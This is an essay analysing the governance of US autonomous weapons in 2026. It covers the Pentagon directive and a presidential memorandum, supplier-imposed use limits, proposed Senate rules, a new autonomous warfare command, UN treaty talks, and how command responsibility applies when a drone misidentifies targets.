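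The swarm's designers could make it abort if the tanks were more than 1 kilometre from where the operator saw them. Tanks moving at 20 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in three minutes, so a column that scattered early would usually escape. A commander who wants the drones to keep searching needs a weapon that senior officials have approved as autonomous, because the directive bars combatant commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon that way without specific approval.

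### A new doctrine, and a directive that has not appeared

The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 goes further than the directive in anticipating autonomy. According to NDTV, its chapter on the future suggests the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

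On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The new version must help ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also calls for controllable AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. The memorandum sets no standard for how much a person must decide before a weapon fires.

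The deadline was 3 September. By early December no new directive had been made public, so the 2023 version remains the latest known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued something it has not published. It approved the April doctrine without any announcement. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it does not have to tell the public.

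A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a quick rewrite. Gallego (2026) was concerned for American troops and their allies and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgment. Patriot's history supports his concern, because the system had shown false tracks in Kuwait and Jordan before its software's mistakes killed anyone.

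CSIS wants the new directive to cover the software that combines sensor reports and assigns targets. Its analysts argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens there, while people still look for autonomy in the drone or missile. They would treat the software as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This would close a gap in the directive, which could otherwise miss software on a server that directs a hundred simple drones, none of which chooses its own target. But the proposed definition would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer who approves each one in 20 seconds, and much of the concern about Gaza was about that kind of software.

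### Whether a supplier may set limits

The memorandum also deals with limits that AI suppliers set. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). When Anthropic refused, Hegseth tried to label it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

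The memorandum adopts Hegseth's position. It orders agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

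There are good reasons not to let a supplier switch off a weapon. A company that could do so during a battle would have a veto over engagements from outside the chain of command, probably without knowing what was happening at the front. A hacker who got into the company's systems could have the same veto.

A contract term lets a supplier refuse a kind of use in advance, but not stop a particular shot. The government objects to such terms on the grounds that elected officials and commanders should decide what a weapon is for. The counterargument is that the developer may know best where its product fails. Lawfulness doesn't guarantee reliability, since an attack can be lawful in principle and still be unsuitable for software that often misidentifies vehicles. The directive already requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing, so a supplier's evidence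 of unreliability can still restrict a weapon's use, but the Pentagon decides how much weight to give that evidence.

### What Congress may add

Congress could put limits into law that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. They would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

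The records could be especially useful to investigators, who could use the target data to tell whether a drone had misidentified a tractor or correctly followed an order to attack vehicles near a farm. Investigators spent years arguing about what the launcher's crew near Tehran saw in 2020, and the Patriot battalion that shot down an American jet in 2003 reportedly had no working data recorders at the time.

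The bill would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would turn the directive's vaguest phrase into law. An earlier bill from the U.S. Senate (2026), which the committee's text largely follows, gives the phrase some structure by sorting autonomous weapons into two levels according to how much danger a failure would pose to human life. This would at least make the Pentagon treat a jammer differently from a bomb, but nearly every weapon meant to kill would fall into the upper level.

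Radio jamming would make the supervision requirement hard to interpret. If an operator must be able to intervene throughout the flight, the law would rule out drones like Ukraine's Hornet whenever they were out of contact. If the weapon only needs a stop command that works while the radio link is up, a drone could comply and still attack for an hour with nobody able to stop it. A timer that ends the mission might count as a way to terminate an attack, but it would not protect a child who walked up to the target before the time ran out.

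The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate's failed a procedural vote. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and both bills will expire if Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even if the bills expire, the rules on autonomous weapons could well return, because Senator Jack Reed, who helped introduce the bill on which the committee based them, is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

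### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command working by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons.

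The president can create the command, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command. If Congress doesn't act, the planners say, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In context, "authorities" seems to mean powers to buy equipment and manage the force rather than authority to fire.

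No published plan settles who would approve an attack by the command's drones. If the command only supplied the drones, regional commanders would presumably set the limits on their use, as they do for other weapons. But the command could still influence those decisions through the drones' design, for instance by choosing whether they fire or hold fire when the link fails.

### Human control or human judgment

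Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Some 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban. The group had not produced a binding agreement by early March 2026, when talks were under way in Geneva. Days earlier, the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's terms. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged governments to act quickly.

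Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", a term with no agreed definition. Under most definitions, a person must understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and be able to limit or stop it. Supporters' legal argument is that the law of armed conflict requires judgments that depend on the circumstances. For example, a bus stopping beside the target can make the expected harm to civilians excessive, and a commander who approved that type of target in the morning would not have taken the bus into account. Supporters also argue that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone.

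The United States prefers its own standard of human judgment and does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible for a drone steering itself to a tank that a pilot has chosen, but much less reassuring when the commander has chosen a petrol station in a city.

A better argument for the American wording is that an officer who approves a machine's recommendation every 20 seconds controls every shot but exercises very little judgment. A ship's captain who spends a morning deciding which speeds, heights and directions should trigger automatic fire exercises a great deal of judgment, even if the missiles then launch faster than anyone can react. A treaty requiring a person to approve each shot would allow the officer's method and forbid the captain's.

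But the flexibility that allows for such cases also makes the American standard very hard to violate. An outsider can't show that a commander used too little judgment when the appropriate amount depends on the weapon, the place and the function. "Meaningful" is no clearer by itself. Instead of relying on "appropriate" or "meaningful", negotiators could agree on limits that inspectors or courts could check, such as how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and whether it may target people.

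The directive already requires keeping to the commander's intended time and area, so the two sides are closer on the practical limits than their slogans suggest. They differ more on who can change the rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review. If the United States joined a treaty, it would be bound until it withdrew. The American alternative is a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

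Any agreement without both the United States and China would leave out the two countries that lead AI development. Security experts from both have called for guardrails on AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The two governments have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, where deciding faster gains little and risks a great deal. Agreement on conventional weapons is harder because each side would worry that jamming would stop its drones while the other's kept attacking.

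### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law under which a commander can be guilty because of crimes committed by subordinates. It is narrower than the U.S. Army's principle that a commander answers for everything a unit does. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out its three elements in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia:

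1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
2. The accused knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
3. The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the people responsible.

The judges looked for effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever the accused's formal rank. They convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, partly for the guards' crimes. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because the prosecution had not proved that he had such control over the camp.

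Suppose a captain sends a drone to search for armoured vehicles, and it kills a farmer on a tractor. The captain chose the area and the settings, and could have kept the drone on the ground, so he or she had at least some control before launch. Whether the captain had "reason to know" would depend on the drone's record. If the same software had attacked three tractors that month and the captain had read the reports, the captain would find it hard to claim surprise. The Senate committee's plan to collect reports of failures would give prosecutors better evidence on this point.

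The rule fails before that point, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has none, so there is no subordinate's crime for which the captain could be responsible as a superior. It is a smaller problem that the drone cannot be punished, because a commander has to prevent or punish, and can prevent further deaths by grounding the drones and having engineers correct the fault.

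The captain could still be guilty of a separate crime, launching an indiscriminate attack, if they knew that the drone could not tell tractors from tanks and sent it over farmland anyway. Command responsibility can then apply one level up. If a colonel knew what the captain was doing and allowed it to continue, all three elements are met, because the colonel's subordinate is a human being who committed a crime.

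Error rates are harder to deal with. A colonel who orders 1,000 attacks with software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can expect about 20 wrong attacks, but can't know which ones. The law accepts that honest mistakes happen in war, so expecting these errors isn't the same as knowing that a crime is coming. But commanders must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and the colonel might have to choose a better weapon or keep this one away from villages. A colonel who had done everything reasonable would probably not be guilty of anything when the drone killed the farmer.

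Human crews also make mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, but a court can at least examine what a crew member believed and what orders they had. In the flight 752 case, an Iranian court could convict the launcher's commander of firing without authorisation. If software had fired the missile under settings that a superior had approved, nobody would have disobeyed an order, and the court would have had to decide whether approving those settings was itself a crime.
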